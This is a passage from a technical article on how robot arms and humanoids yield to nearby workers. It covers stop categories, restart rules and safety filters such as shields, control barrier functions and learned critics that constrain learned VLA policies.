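|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Some time | The arm can still stop before contact, or contact at the lower speed would stay within the body's limits |
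| Keep more distance | Time and working space | The detour is free of obstacles and other people |
| Pause on the path | Time, until the person leaves | The arm isn't pressing on anyone, and its motors can hold it and its load still |
| Stop and cut motor power | Time, plus a restart | The arm isn't pressing on anyone, and its brakes and gripper hold without power |
| Back away | Its place in the task | The space behind it is clear, and nobody is caught on the gripper |
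| Go limp | Control over where the arm goes | The arm's weight can't fall on anyone, and it isn't carrying a load |
| Hand over to a person | The decision about what to do next | Someone is available who understands the situation, and the robot can wait safely |

The best choice is usually the least disruptive fallback whose condition holds. If the robot can't tell whether a condition holds, it should assume the condition fails. This often rules out backing away, because a wrist camera points towards the box and can't show a second worker behind the arm.

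Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, can yield by moving out of someone's way, stopping or sitting down, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the choice depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

Handing over to a person takes longest, so the robot must be able to receive instructions while it waits. Harms (2026) argues in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* that AI agents in general should stop acting but keep listening when they don't know how to proceed, because people can then correct them more easily if they are mistaken. For a robot, this means cutting power to the motors but leaving the cameras and radio on.

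### Stop categories and the protective stop

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns that the arm may then leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake under control and cuts the power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop brakes in the same way but leaves the power on.

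A category 0 stop relies on the fewest parts, so Universal Robots uses it when the safety controls have a fault. It also wears the brakes, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category*, and the robot needs a restart after a category 0 or 1 stop. After a category 2 stop, Rainbow's arms enter a safe operating stop, where the safety controller checks that the joints stay still. This suits a short pause for a passing worker, but the motors still have power, so they can move the arm if the drive fails.

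A protective stop is an automatic stop that protects a person and lets the robot resume its task afterwards. The term describes the stop's purpose, so a protective stop can belong to any of the three stop categories. According to the manual *Robot stopping functions*, a safety-rated sensor typically triggers the stop through an input on the robot controller, and an emergency stop is no substitute for such safeguards.

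ISO 10218-2 requires both kinds of stop, but by default the protective stop must be more reliable. IBF Solutions lists performance level d for the protective stop and the lower level c for the emergency stop, on a scale from a to e that grades how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. The difference makes sense because a protective stop has to work even when the worker hasn't noticed the arm.

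### Braking or swerving

At 1.0 m/s, the packing arm travels 0.25 m between the stop signal and standstill. If it brakes along its planned path, only its speed changes, so it stops within the next 0.25 m of a curve that the planner has already checked for collisions with the shelf and the box. The safety system therefore needs to compare only that short stretch with the places the worker could reach, and it can do this before the motion begins.

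A swerve creates a new path, which the system has to check against everything nearby in a few hundredths of a second. It also leaves the arm moving. If the arm accelerates sideways at 3.3 m/s² instead of braking at that rate, after 0.3 s it has moved 0.15 m sideways and 0.30 m forward, and is travelling at 1.4 m/s with twice its initial kinetic energy. If the worker has dodged in the same direction, the collision will be worse than the one the arm was avoiding.

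Swerving is better than braking when somebody is already within the braking distance and there is free space to one side. The separation distance is meant to prevent that situation. If the arm instead steers aside early, it can still brake if the worker changes direction. The filter that Parma and colleagues tested gained most of its productivity by steering aside early.

A category 0 stop makes braking a less attractive option because the joints come to rest at different times, so the gripper drifts off the checked path. The system then has to keep a wider band clear around that path.

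A learned policy may also have too little planned path left to brake along. Suppose the packing arm's VLA outputs one-second action chunks and a worker appears when 0.1 s of the current chunk remains. The arm has 0.10 m of planned path left but needs 0.25 m to stop. The controller should request the next chunk while at least 0.25 s of the current one remains, or append a stopping motion to every chunk.

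### When stopping is the wrong response

Stopping when in doubt is usually a good policy for an arm bolted to the floor. The policy assumes that the danger ends when the motion ends, that the robot can stay stopped, and that nobody needs it to move.

The first assumption fails when a hand is pinned. Suppose the gripper traps a hand against the rim of the box and stops after compressing the hand by 4 mm. At the hand's stiffness of 75 N/mm, the gripper presses with 300 N, more than twice the 140 N limit, and locked brakes will maintain that force. Backing off by just over 2 mm would bring the force below the limit, and backing off by 4 mm would free the hand.

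The arm can usually do this by retracing the last few millimetres of its path. But if a finger is caught in the gripper, reversing would drag the worker along, so the gripper should open first. Going limp would let the worker push the arm away, but only if the motors still support its weight. Without that support, a 20 kg arm hinged at its base, with its far end resting on the worker's hand, would press with roughly 100 N, and the gripper and carton would add another 20 N.

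Hot and sharp tools also stay dangerous after the arm stops. According to IBF Solutions, a protective stop has to end every hazardous function that the protective device is meant to control, which can include a heater or a spinning blade. But a glue nozzle can burn someone for minutes after its heater switches off, and a box cutter can't be turned off. The arm should withdraw or cover such a tool while the worker is still out of reach. Once a hand is beside the blade, holding the blade still is probably safer, because pulling it away could cut the hand.

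A robot holding a raised load may not be able to remain stopped. A suction gripper can drop its carton when the power goes off, and motors that hold a heavy load for a long time heat up. Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kg and work at heights up to 2.2 m, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report. A 22.7 kg load dropped from that height would hit the head of a person 1.7 m tall at about 3 m/s. The gripper therefore needs to keep hold of the load without power. If the space below is clear, the robot should lower the load before switching off, and if somebody is underneath, it should hold the load still until they move.

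People may need a robot to move, for example when a mobile robot has stopped in a doorway because they are approaching to get out. The area won't clear until the robot leaves. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5, sliding it aside would take about 630 N, more than most people can push alone. A mobile robot should enter a doorway only when it can see enough free space to get all the way through. If people arrive after it enters, it should continue out slowly enough that contact would be harmless.

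None of these cases justifies continuing the task. A better rule is for the robot to move to the nearest state where it can stay without hurting anyone. For the packing arm, that usually means stopping where it is.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warn that a humanoid weighing more than 60 kg could collapse after a serious failure and trap a person underneath. Digit 5 weighs about twice that and is 1.81 m tall. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at

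$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.81 \times 1.81} \approx 7.3 \text{ m/s}.$$

A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly. But a person standing 1.5 m away would still be within its reach as it fell, even though they would be outside the packing arm's separation distance of 1.15 m. A category 0 stop could therefore injure someone the robot would otherwise have missed.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that Agility gave an earlier version of Digit a category 1 stop. When somebody presses the emergency stop button, Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility also added a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d, which heise gives as a chance of dangerous failure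 between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

That figure covers the safety controller's functions but not the robot's balance. Until Digit is stable, it depends on its leg motors, its balance sensors and the software that coordinates them. If one of these fails, the robot may fall before it completes the stop. The packing arm doesn't have this problem because its brakes hold it whatever the software does.

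Sitting down reduces the danger because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall and can probably lose power without toppling. Tangermann reports that in Agility's promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Sitting down takes time and floor space, so the robot has to start before the person is close enough for it to fall on them. No one yet knows how well this works in ordinary use. Agility plans to give selected customers access in the first half of 2027, and 凤凰网 notes that only real deployments can show how the safety functions perform over long periods.

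### The draft standard for robots that balance

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. When ISO proposed a new standard for them, it noted that the one for driverless trucks excludes them. That proposal led to the draft ISO 25785-1, whose definition includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

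ISO lists the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, so consultation among the committee's members has begun. A public enquiry and a final approval stage normally follow. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, gives a three-year schedule from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European version, prEN ISO 25785-1.

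ISO's public summary describes the draft's scope but gives little detail about its requirements. The draft covers all significant hazards of these robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, during intended use and misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover how builders integrate the robots into a workplace.

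The summary doesn't specify a stop category, stopping time or fall test, so a manufacturer can't cite it to justify a particular way of stopping. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The final text may therefore require a robot to reach a stable state without specifying whether it should sit, kneel or widen its stance.

### Starting again

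Suppose the packing arm stops whenever someone comes within 1.15 m and restarts as soon as they are further away. If the sensor's reading varies by 5 cm either way, a worker standing still at 1.15 m will make the arm stop and restart repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by setting a larger distance for restarting, such as 1.35 m, which makes the gap between the two distances twice the full variation in the reading. However, a worker who settles at 1.25 m after a stop will keep the arm stopped indefinitely, unless engineers let it resume at a lower speed.

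The arm should also restart only after the area has appeared clear for longer than a walking person could stay hidden. A worker who walks at 0.8 m/s behind a stack of cartons 2.4 m wide is out of sight for three seconds. If the arm restarts after one second, the worker may emerge just as the arm reaches full speed. Waiting three seconds at each of 60 stops takes only three minutes per shift. But if the worker could remain behind the stack, no waiting time is enough, and the system needs evidence that the worker has left or must treat the hidden space as occupied.

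The robot can restart on a signal from its sensors after a brief pause if they cover the whole area. If someone could walk past the sensors and stand undetected near the arm, the restart should require a person outside the area, with a full view of it, to press a reset button. The learned policy can request a restart but shouldn't be able to authorise one, because the error that made it miss a worker could also make it wrongly classify the area as clear.

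Some robot arms let the person beside them decide when to resume work. With Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a worker can restart the job by nudging the arm, provided its tool is inside a zone set up for collaboration. This gives the choice to the person most at risk, but an accidental bump could register as a nudge, and the worker can't consent for others nearby.

Many more people can be allowed to stop a robot than to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only a little time, as long as the robot can stop safely. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager halt a Digit 5 immediately.

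A robot and a person can also end up waiting for each other. When they meet in a narrow aisle, the robot should give the person priority and show it by backing into a free space. If it can't back up, it should signal that it is waiting, then ask. If the person stands still for a few seconds, the robot shouldn't take that as permission to drive on at full speed, because the person may be reading a label or may not have seen the robot.

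Two robots can use a fixed order of priority to decide which moves first. Without one, each can wait a random time before moving. If each chooses from four possible delays, they will choose the same one 25% of the time, but the chance of three ties in a row is 1.6%.

### An exit for every stage of an action

A robot sometimes has to break off a task when nobody is in danger, such as when a supervisor cancels an order while the packing arm is holding a carton in the air. In the proposal *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers should define an approved exit for such cases. Stopping midway can create risks, so the right exit depends on how far the action has progressed.

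Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. An action can be perfectly safe and still be unauthorised. When permission lapses, the arm usually has time to leave things tidy, whereas a hand in the box may leave it only a few tenths of a second. For the packing arm, the exits might look like this:

| Stage | Order cancelled, nobody near | Hand appears in the box |
|---|---|---|
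| Reaching for a carton | Withdraw without gripping it | Slow down or pause |
| Carrying it over the box | Put it back on the table | Brake and keep hold of it |
| Lowering it into the box | Lift it out again and put it back | Brake, and back off if it is pressing on the hand |
| Folding a flap | Let the flap rise slowly | Pause, and stop pushing on the flap |

If a hand appears while the arm is putting a cancelled carton back, the exit for danger has to take over.

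Many factories already have part of such a plan. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML, a set of standard operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for controlling batch processes, but advises engineers to check which stages they cover. The stage is harder to identify with a VLA because it outputs a stream of motions without stage labels. A separate component has to detect whether the gripper is reaching, carrying or lowering, and it needs a cautious default for when it can't identify the stage.

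To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. If the wrong exit occurs only during 0.2 s of a ten-second cycle, each trial has a 2% chance of catching it, so engineers need 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, because an arm that executes each one-second chunk in full could keep working on a cancelled order for up to a second.

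In *Initiation Safety*, Meng and Cruz (2026) argue that a robot should need separate authorisation for the first social action that is hard to undo, such as an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's space. They object that current systems often treat a confident VLA prediction as permission to act. Their proposal would make yielding easier, since an arm that hasn't yet picked up the carton can wait without putting anything down.

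### Showing people that the robot is yielding

It is hard to tell what a stopped robot will do next, so the robot should signal it. Digit 5 gives visual and sound cues when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A worker who wants to reach into the box also needs to know that the arm has detected them and will stay still. A robot could show this with a separate light that stays on while it yields.

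Such a light can also mislead a second worker, who may assume that it applies to them when it came on because the arm detected someone else. The arm should therefore show that it is yielding only while it is holding still for everybody, and it should warn workers early enough for them to react before it restarts. If a worker needs 1 s to understand the warning and 0.5 s to withdraw a hand, a warning 0.5 s before the arm moves is too late.

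The reports on Digit 5's launch give no measurements of how people respond to its cues. Tangermann found the kneeling "oddly reassuring", but that is one journalist's reaction to a promotional video. A useful trial would measure how quickly workers understand that the robot is waiting, and how often they reach in when it isn't waiting. The second measurement matters more, because a signal that makes people trust the robot too readily could increase injuries even if it saves time.

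Whatever the results of such a trial, engineers shouldn't use a light or buzzer to justify a shorter separation distance. A worker facing away from the robot won't see the light, and one wearing ear protection may not hear the buzzer.

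## Safety filters that make a learned policy yield

Engineers can add a safety filter to a finished policy without retraining it. The filter has only a few milliseconds to check each action, and it can't rely on the policy, because the policy's output may be wrong.

### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

Thumm and Althoff built a shield, a filter that lets an action through only if a complete, verified stopping motion remains available afterwards. Their policy moves a six-joint arm at a table where a person works. Every 200 ms it proposes a goal, a set of joint angles up to 0.4 rad from the current ones. The shield runs every 4 ms and repeats four steps:

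1. It plans the next 4 ms of motion towards the goal.
2. It plans a full stop from the end of that short motion, along the same path.
3. It checks both motions against the person's reachable set.
4. If contact is impossible, the arm carries out the 4 ms of motion and the shield stores the new stop. Otherwise the arm follows the last stop that passed the check.

The safety proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, so it needs no motion to stop. Suppose the shield has a verified stop at the start of some cycle. If the new check succeeds, the arm moves for 4 ms and then has a newly verified stop. If the check fails, the arm follows the stored stop, the rest of which has already passed the check. Either way, the arm has a verified stop at the start of the next cycle, and therefore of every later cycle. The stored stop stays valid when the person moves because the check covered every movement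 they could make until the arm was still.

The argument assumes nothing about the policy. A network with random weights would be just as safe, though it would pack no boxes.

The shield runs 50 times as often as the policy, which lets the arm work closer to people. If each check covered a 200 ms action and then a 300 ms stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s could travel 1.0 m before the arm stopped. With a 4 ms step, it could travel only 0.61 m. Thumm and Althoff also let the arm brake harder than it normally accelerates, at up to 10 rad/s² instead of 2 rad/s². A joint turning at 2 rad/s then stops in a little over 0.2 s instead of at least 1 s. Each check took 0.5 ms on average on a laptop.

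The proof depends on conditions outside the software. It holds only if no joint of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s and the sensors locate every joint within a known error. The arm must follow its planned motion exactly, although later versions require only a bound on the deviation. The robot must also be harmless when stopped, which isn't true of an arm carrying a hot glue nozzle or a humanoid that needs its motors to stay upright. The controller computes no reachable set for a worker hidden behind the shelf unless it treats the unseen space as occupied.

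Thumm and Althoff compared policies with and without the shield in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walks to the table and turns a wrench. With random goals, the moving arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both policies reached about 65% of their goals. In a harder test, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded policy collided in about 25% of episodes late in training and never learned to get past the person, whereas the shielded one learned to go around them.

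About 10% of the shielded episodes with random goals still ended in contact, because the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. Separation monitoring permits contact with a stationary arm, and a real person would usually walk around the arm. Every episode used the same recording, shifted slightly in time and position, so the absence of harmful collisions mostly confirms that the software matches the proof. The case for using the shield near real workers depends on the assumptions about speed, sensing and braking.

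### The SARA shield and permitted contact

Unlike this first shield, the SARA shield of Thumm and colleagues also accepts motions that could touch the person, provided the arm's kinetic energy would be low enough. It applies one energy limit if the body part could move away freely and another, often much lower, if the arm could clamp it.

The shield uses geometry to determine when clamping is impossible. The arm can trap a hand only if the hand could reach both a robot link and a fixed surface, or two links at once. The gap must also be narrower than the hand, and some point on the link must be moving towards the surface. When the packing arm lifts a carton away from the rim of the box, no part of the arm approaches the rim, so it can't crush a hand there. If two hands could lie on top of each other, the shield adds their thicknesses and uses the lower of their limits.

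The limits for blunt and edged tools are:

| Body part | Blunt tool, free or clamped | Edged tool, free | Edged tool, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.02 J |

For an effective mass of 12 kg, the hand limits correspond to speeds of 0.29 m/s with a blunt gripper, 0.25 m/s with an edged one beside the hand, and 0.06 m/s with an edged one that could press the hand against the rim. The blunt-gripper speed is about twice the 0.15 m/s that the steady-force limit gave for a clamped hand, because the 0.49 J limit covers only the brief first phase of contact. The shield doesn't limit the squeeze that follows. In the experiments, the arm responded to that squeeze within 100 ms, using a force sensor on the tool.

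To measure how much safety rules reduce productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stopped robot. They then simulated a pick-and-place robot moving near the recorded people under different safety rules. The table shows how much of its path the robot covered under each rule when it had a blunt tool, compared with a robot that had no safety rule.

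| Safety rule | Path covered |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Shield that permits no contact with a moving arm | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Most of the gain comes from allowing gentle contact. The last ten points come from recognising when clamping is impossible. The benefit is easy to understand for edged tools but less clear for a blunt tool, since the published limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not the hand can move away.

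On a real arm with an edged tool, the SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, while the shield that permits no contact completed 55.9%. Thumm and colleagues also pressed the arm against a force-measuring device 100 times, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and the arm never exceeded the limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so the test shows how well the shield controls energy but not how well the system tracks people. In further collisions with a pendulum, the pendulum received less energy than the limit, though the arm may have carried more than it transferred.

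The proof also assumes that the person doesn't drive a hand or head into the arm, because the shield limits only the robot's energy. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* applied the SARA limits to its factory robot and found the robot safe for hands, arms and torso in the zone where it slows for people. The analysis left out the head because the robot works below 1.2 m. That is reasonable for someone standing, but a person bending down to pick up a dropped part could have their head below that height.

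In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, a later paper from the group, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replace motion-capture markers with cameras. They give the SARA shield learned forecasts and conformal margins, which enclose a volume 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case sets. They bound the chance of a dangerous failure at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, and call this necessary but not sufficient for that level. The test data had a person in the robot's workspace for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for a worker who stays there for the full hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 25 times the limit.

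### Control barrier functions

A filter can also work without planning a stop, by limiting how quickly the robot uses up its remaining margin, as the pedestrian filter of Gonzales and colleagues does. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The filter then requires every action $u$ to satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

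where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all. If the arm starts in a safe state and the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative. A function for which some allowed action always exists is a control barrier function.

Many actions may satisfy the condition, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the one closest to the policy's proposal:

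$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Suppose the packing arm moves straight towards a worker at speed $v$, the gap between them is $d$, and the arm must stay at least 0.5 m away. Then $h = d - 0.5$. If the worker approaches at speed $w$, the gap shrinks at $v + w$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha(d - 0.5) - w.$$

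With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the limits are:

| Gap | Worker standing still | Worker approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | −0.5 m/s |

If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s at a gap of 0.9 m, the filter reduces the speed to 0.8 m/s when the worker stands still and to 0.3 m/s when the worker approaches. A negative limit means the arm has to back away, which may be impossible if there is a shelf behind it.

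The constant $\alpha$ determines how late the arm slows down. An arm that follows the limit towards a motionless worker decelerates at $\alpha v$. At 1.0 m/s, this is 2 m/s² with $\alpha = 2$, which is within the packing arm's 3.3 m/s². With $\alpha = 5$ it is 5 m/s², so the arm couldn't keep to the limit. A sudden movement by the worker causes the same problem at any $\alpha$. If the worker at 0.9 m starts walking towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the limit drops at once from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s, but the arm needs 0.15 s to lose that much speed. The simple filter gives no guarantee during that time.

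Parma and colleagues include braking in the function $h$. They predict the smallest gap that would occur if the arm kept its speed during the reaction time and then braked to a stop, and subtract 0.25 m to get $h$. The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration, so the arm can move faster near someone who is already slowing down, but it assumes that this acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped. If someone stands still and then lunges, the only protection is the 0.25 m allowance and predictions updated 500 times a second, which is a weaker guarantee than a reachable set gives.

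When no action satisfies the condition, their controller brakes as hard as it can. This is a sensible fallback, but unlike the shield's stored stop, it has not been verified beforehand to finish in time.

### Filters with a learned safety critic

For a complicated robot, engineers may not be able to write down a suitable $h$. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes one. It assigns each state the smallest margin the robot will ever have from then on if it acts as well as possible against the worst disturbances. A negative value means harm is already unavoidable.

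The classical method stores these values on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. A six-joint arm has six angles and six speeds. With 20 grid points for each, the grid has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries before it includes any variables for the person.

Learned filters replace the grid with a neural network called a safety critic. Engineers train the critic by trial and error to predict how much margin will remain after a given action, and train a fallback policy to choose the action with the highest predicted margin. During operation, the filter may switch to the fallback policy whenever the critic predicts a violation. It may also search for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that has a high enough predicted margin.

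Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, tested such filters on a robot hand that must not drop what it holds. They note that learned filters gain flexibility "at the cost of guarantees". In simulations with a rubber duck, the unfiltered hand dropped the duck in 9.1% of attempts and reached 92.1% of its goals. With a filter that intervened when the critic predicted a failure, drops fell only to 8.2%, and goals reached fell to 79.3%. The strictest of three listed versions of the nearest-action filter lowered drops to 4.8% but reached only 82.0% of goals. A filter with a poor critic can therefore interrupt the task often and still miss most failures.

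Chuang and colleagues had more success with a network that learned small corrections to the policy's actions. On the real hand with motion capture, the network cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts. With only a wrist camera, it cut drops of a wineglass from 51 to 40 in 300 attempts. The correction network depends on training in the same way as a reachability filter, and it also became much less effective when the robot saw the object poorly.

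An engineer can judge whether 2 m/s is a reasonable bound on a hand's speed, but nobody can inspect a critic's million network weights to find the postures it misjudges. Near people, the guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the critic's predictions are in situations that may not have occurred in training.

A learned filter could still handle rules that are hard to express in metres or joules. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a single reachability filter that takes its constraint as a written sentence, and compares it with separate filters each trained for one constraint. With such a filter, a supervisor could write a rule that forbids the packing arm from carrying open blades past people. The filter would be useful alongside a distance or energy limit, but a poor replacement for one.

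### Braking on the path or steering off it

A barrier filter often changes the arm's direction as well as its speed. Suppose the policy outputs a diagonal movement past a worker, at 0.7 m/s towards them and 0.7 m/s sideways, and the filter allows only 0.2 m/s towards them. The filter picks the nearest allowed action, which keeps the sideways speed, so the angle between the arm's path and the worker's direction grows from 45° to about 74°. After a second, the arm is half a metre from where the policy would have put it.

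A policy trained by imitation may have no useful response from a position that no demonstration passed through. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) address this problem for diffusion policies in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. These policies generate an action chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them until they resemble demonstrated motion. The paper's filter, PACS, turns the chunk into one smooth path, then applies the same kind of shield as SARA, which slows or stops the arm while keeping it on that path. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble the demonstrations when the arm is slow or stopped.

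Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. The arm succeeded in 69% of runs when it had to avoid contact with the ball while moving, and in 72% when gentle contact was acceptable. With braking switched off in the same software, it succeeded in 70%, so yielding had almost no effect on success. A barrier filter succeeded in only 4%. An ordinary unfiltered controller succeeded in 91%. The PACS software probably scored lower because converting the policy's commands into joint motion made the arm less precise.

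A real arm then sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and fed a printed face with a fork. Over 30 runs for each combination of task and policy, average success was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. The unfiltered policies violated the safety limits in every run and for 56% of the time, while the filtered ones never did. In the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 43% for the barrier filter.

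This seems to conflict with the simulation by Parma and colleagues, in which steering aside greatly increased output. But their robot followed a fixed, programmed path, and the controller steered it back to that path after each detour. A learned policy has to choose its next action from wherever the filter has left the robot. Steering aside therefore suits a robot with a known path better than one that has only demonstrations to draw on.

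Large detours are a problem even for a programmed robot, because the arm may hit a shelf or confuse the worker. Parma and colleagues' other controller can slow the arm down and lets it leave the path only within a set band. It reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

If a filter only brakes the arm along its path and a worker rests a hand there, the arm will wait until the hand moves or the policy proposes another route. Successful sorting runs took 32.6 s on average with a person present and 21.7 s with the workspace empty, although the empty test also used a fixed arrangement of blocks. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead collects more varied demonstrations, so that the policy can cope after a filter has moved the arm aside.

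### Filters for VLAs among moving objects

VLAs add the problem of telling the filter what to avoid. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that part of a VLA's internal attention reliably marks the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter uses this attention to identify the target at every step and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. If it can't identify the target clearly, it treats everything as an obstacle. If no safe action exists, it stops the arm.

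In four sets of simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the arm hit something in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with a filter that located obstacles only at the start, and 27% with Park and colleagues' filter. Filtering with old positions therefore helped little. Their method guards only the gripper, and they trained its tracker to find objects that a robot can handle, so the tracker would need retraining to find a worker's arm.

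*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends protection to the wrist and forearm. The filter encloses them and the gripper in five ellipsoids and applies a barrier condition to each. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it, and a depth camera supplies its shape. Simple image tracking then moves the object's ellipsoid four times a second. The barrier calculation takes about 2 ms on a laptop processor, while the VLA takes 177 ms to produce each action chunk.

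The benchmark covers six conditions, from an object that stays still to one that moves 300 mm across the table. It counts a collision whenever the robot displaces the object by more than 1 mm from where it should be.

| Average over six conditions | No filter | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Collision with recorded contact between robot and object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
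| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

A small physical arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without.

### Why collisions remained

In about half of the remaining collisions, the simulator recorded no contact between the robot and the object, so some of them were light, indirect disturbances. In the other half, the robot failed to keep clear of the object. To find out why, Agarwal took the condition where the object moves 300 mm and stops, and replaced parts of the system with exact information from the simulator.

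| What the filter used | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Camera estimate from the start of the episode | 30.3% |
| Camera estimate updated by tracking | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and position throughout | 18.4% |

Better perception would therefore remove only about four of the 22 points. The remaining 18.4% occurred even though the filter had perfect information about the object, so they must come from the control method or from what it leaves out. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. The filter only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move, holds each command for 50 ms, and ignores the object's speed.

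It also has a dangerous fallback, which is to carry out the policy's original action if no action satisfies all the conditions. Near a person, the arm should stop instead, as it does with the filters of Park and Parma and their colleagues.

These omissions would matter more around people. Objects in the benchmark moved at 50 mm/s, or 12.5 mm in the quarter-second between tracking updates, whereas a walking worker covers 400 mm in that time. The tracker also assumes that an object keeps its shape and height, but a worker's shape and height change when reaching into a box. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the wrong name and the filter guarded the wrong object. Agarwal claims no guarantee for moving hazards and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

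### Learned action checkers

Some filters use another network, instead of geometry, to score proposed actions. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the camera images, the instruction and the action chunk to estimate whether the chunk is good enough to execute. If the score is too low, the VLA generates another chunk, up to a fixed number of attempts. This raised average task success in simulation from 30.79% to 37.62%.

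Pre-VLA passed 2% of the bad actions in its test set, and each check took 184 ms, during which a worker can walk 0.29 m. If all candidate actions fail, the robot still executes the one with the best score. The training labels also mix safety with progress on the task, so a low score may only mean that the gripper is about to miss a cup. Such a checker may prevent clumsy motions, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether the arm is allowed to move near a hand.

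### Choosing and combining filters

The figures for the effect on the task come from different robots and tests, so they show how each filter hinders the task but can't be used to rank the filters.

| Filter | Information needed about the person | Guarantee if its assumptions hold | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield without permitted contact | Position of every body part within a known error, top speed | Arm is at rest before contact | Covered 59% of the unfiltered path |
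| SARA shield | The same, plus nearby surfaces that could trap them | Contact energy stays below the limit | Covered 93% of the unfiltered path |
| Path-consistent braking | The same as the shield it uses | The same as that shield | Success unchanged, but longer runs |
| Barrier filter with predicted stop | Position, speed and acceleration | Minimum gap, while an allowed action exists | High throughput, but detours |
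| Learned safety critic | Whatever its training included | None | Fewer goals reached |
| Multi-link filter | Shape and position of one object | None for moving hazards | Success almost unchanged |
| Learned action checker | No explicit measurements | None | Each decision took 1.1 s instead of 0.6 s |

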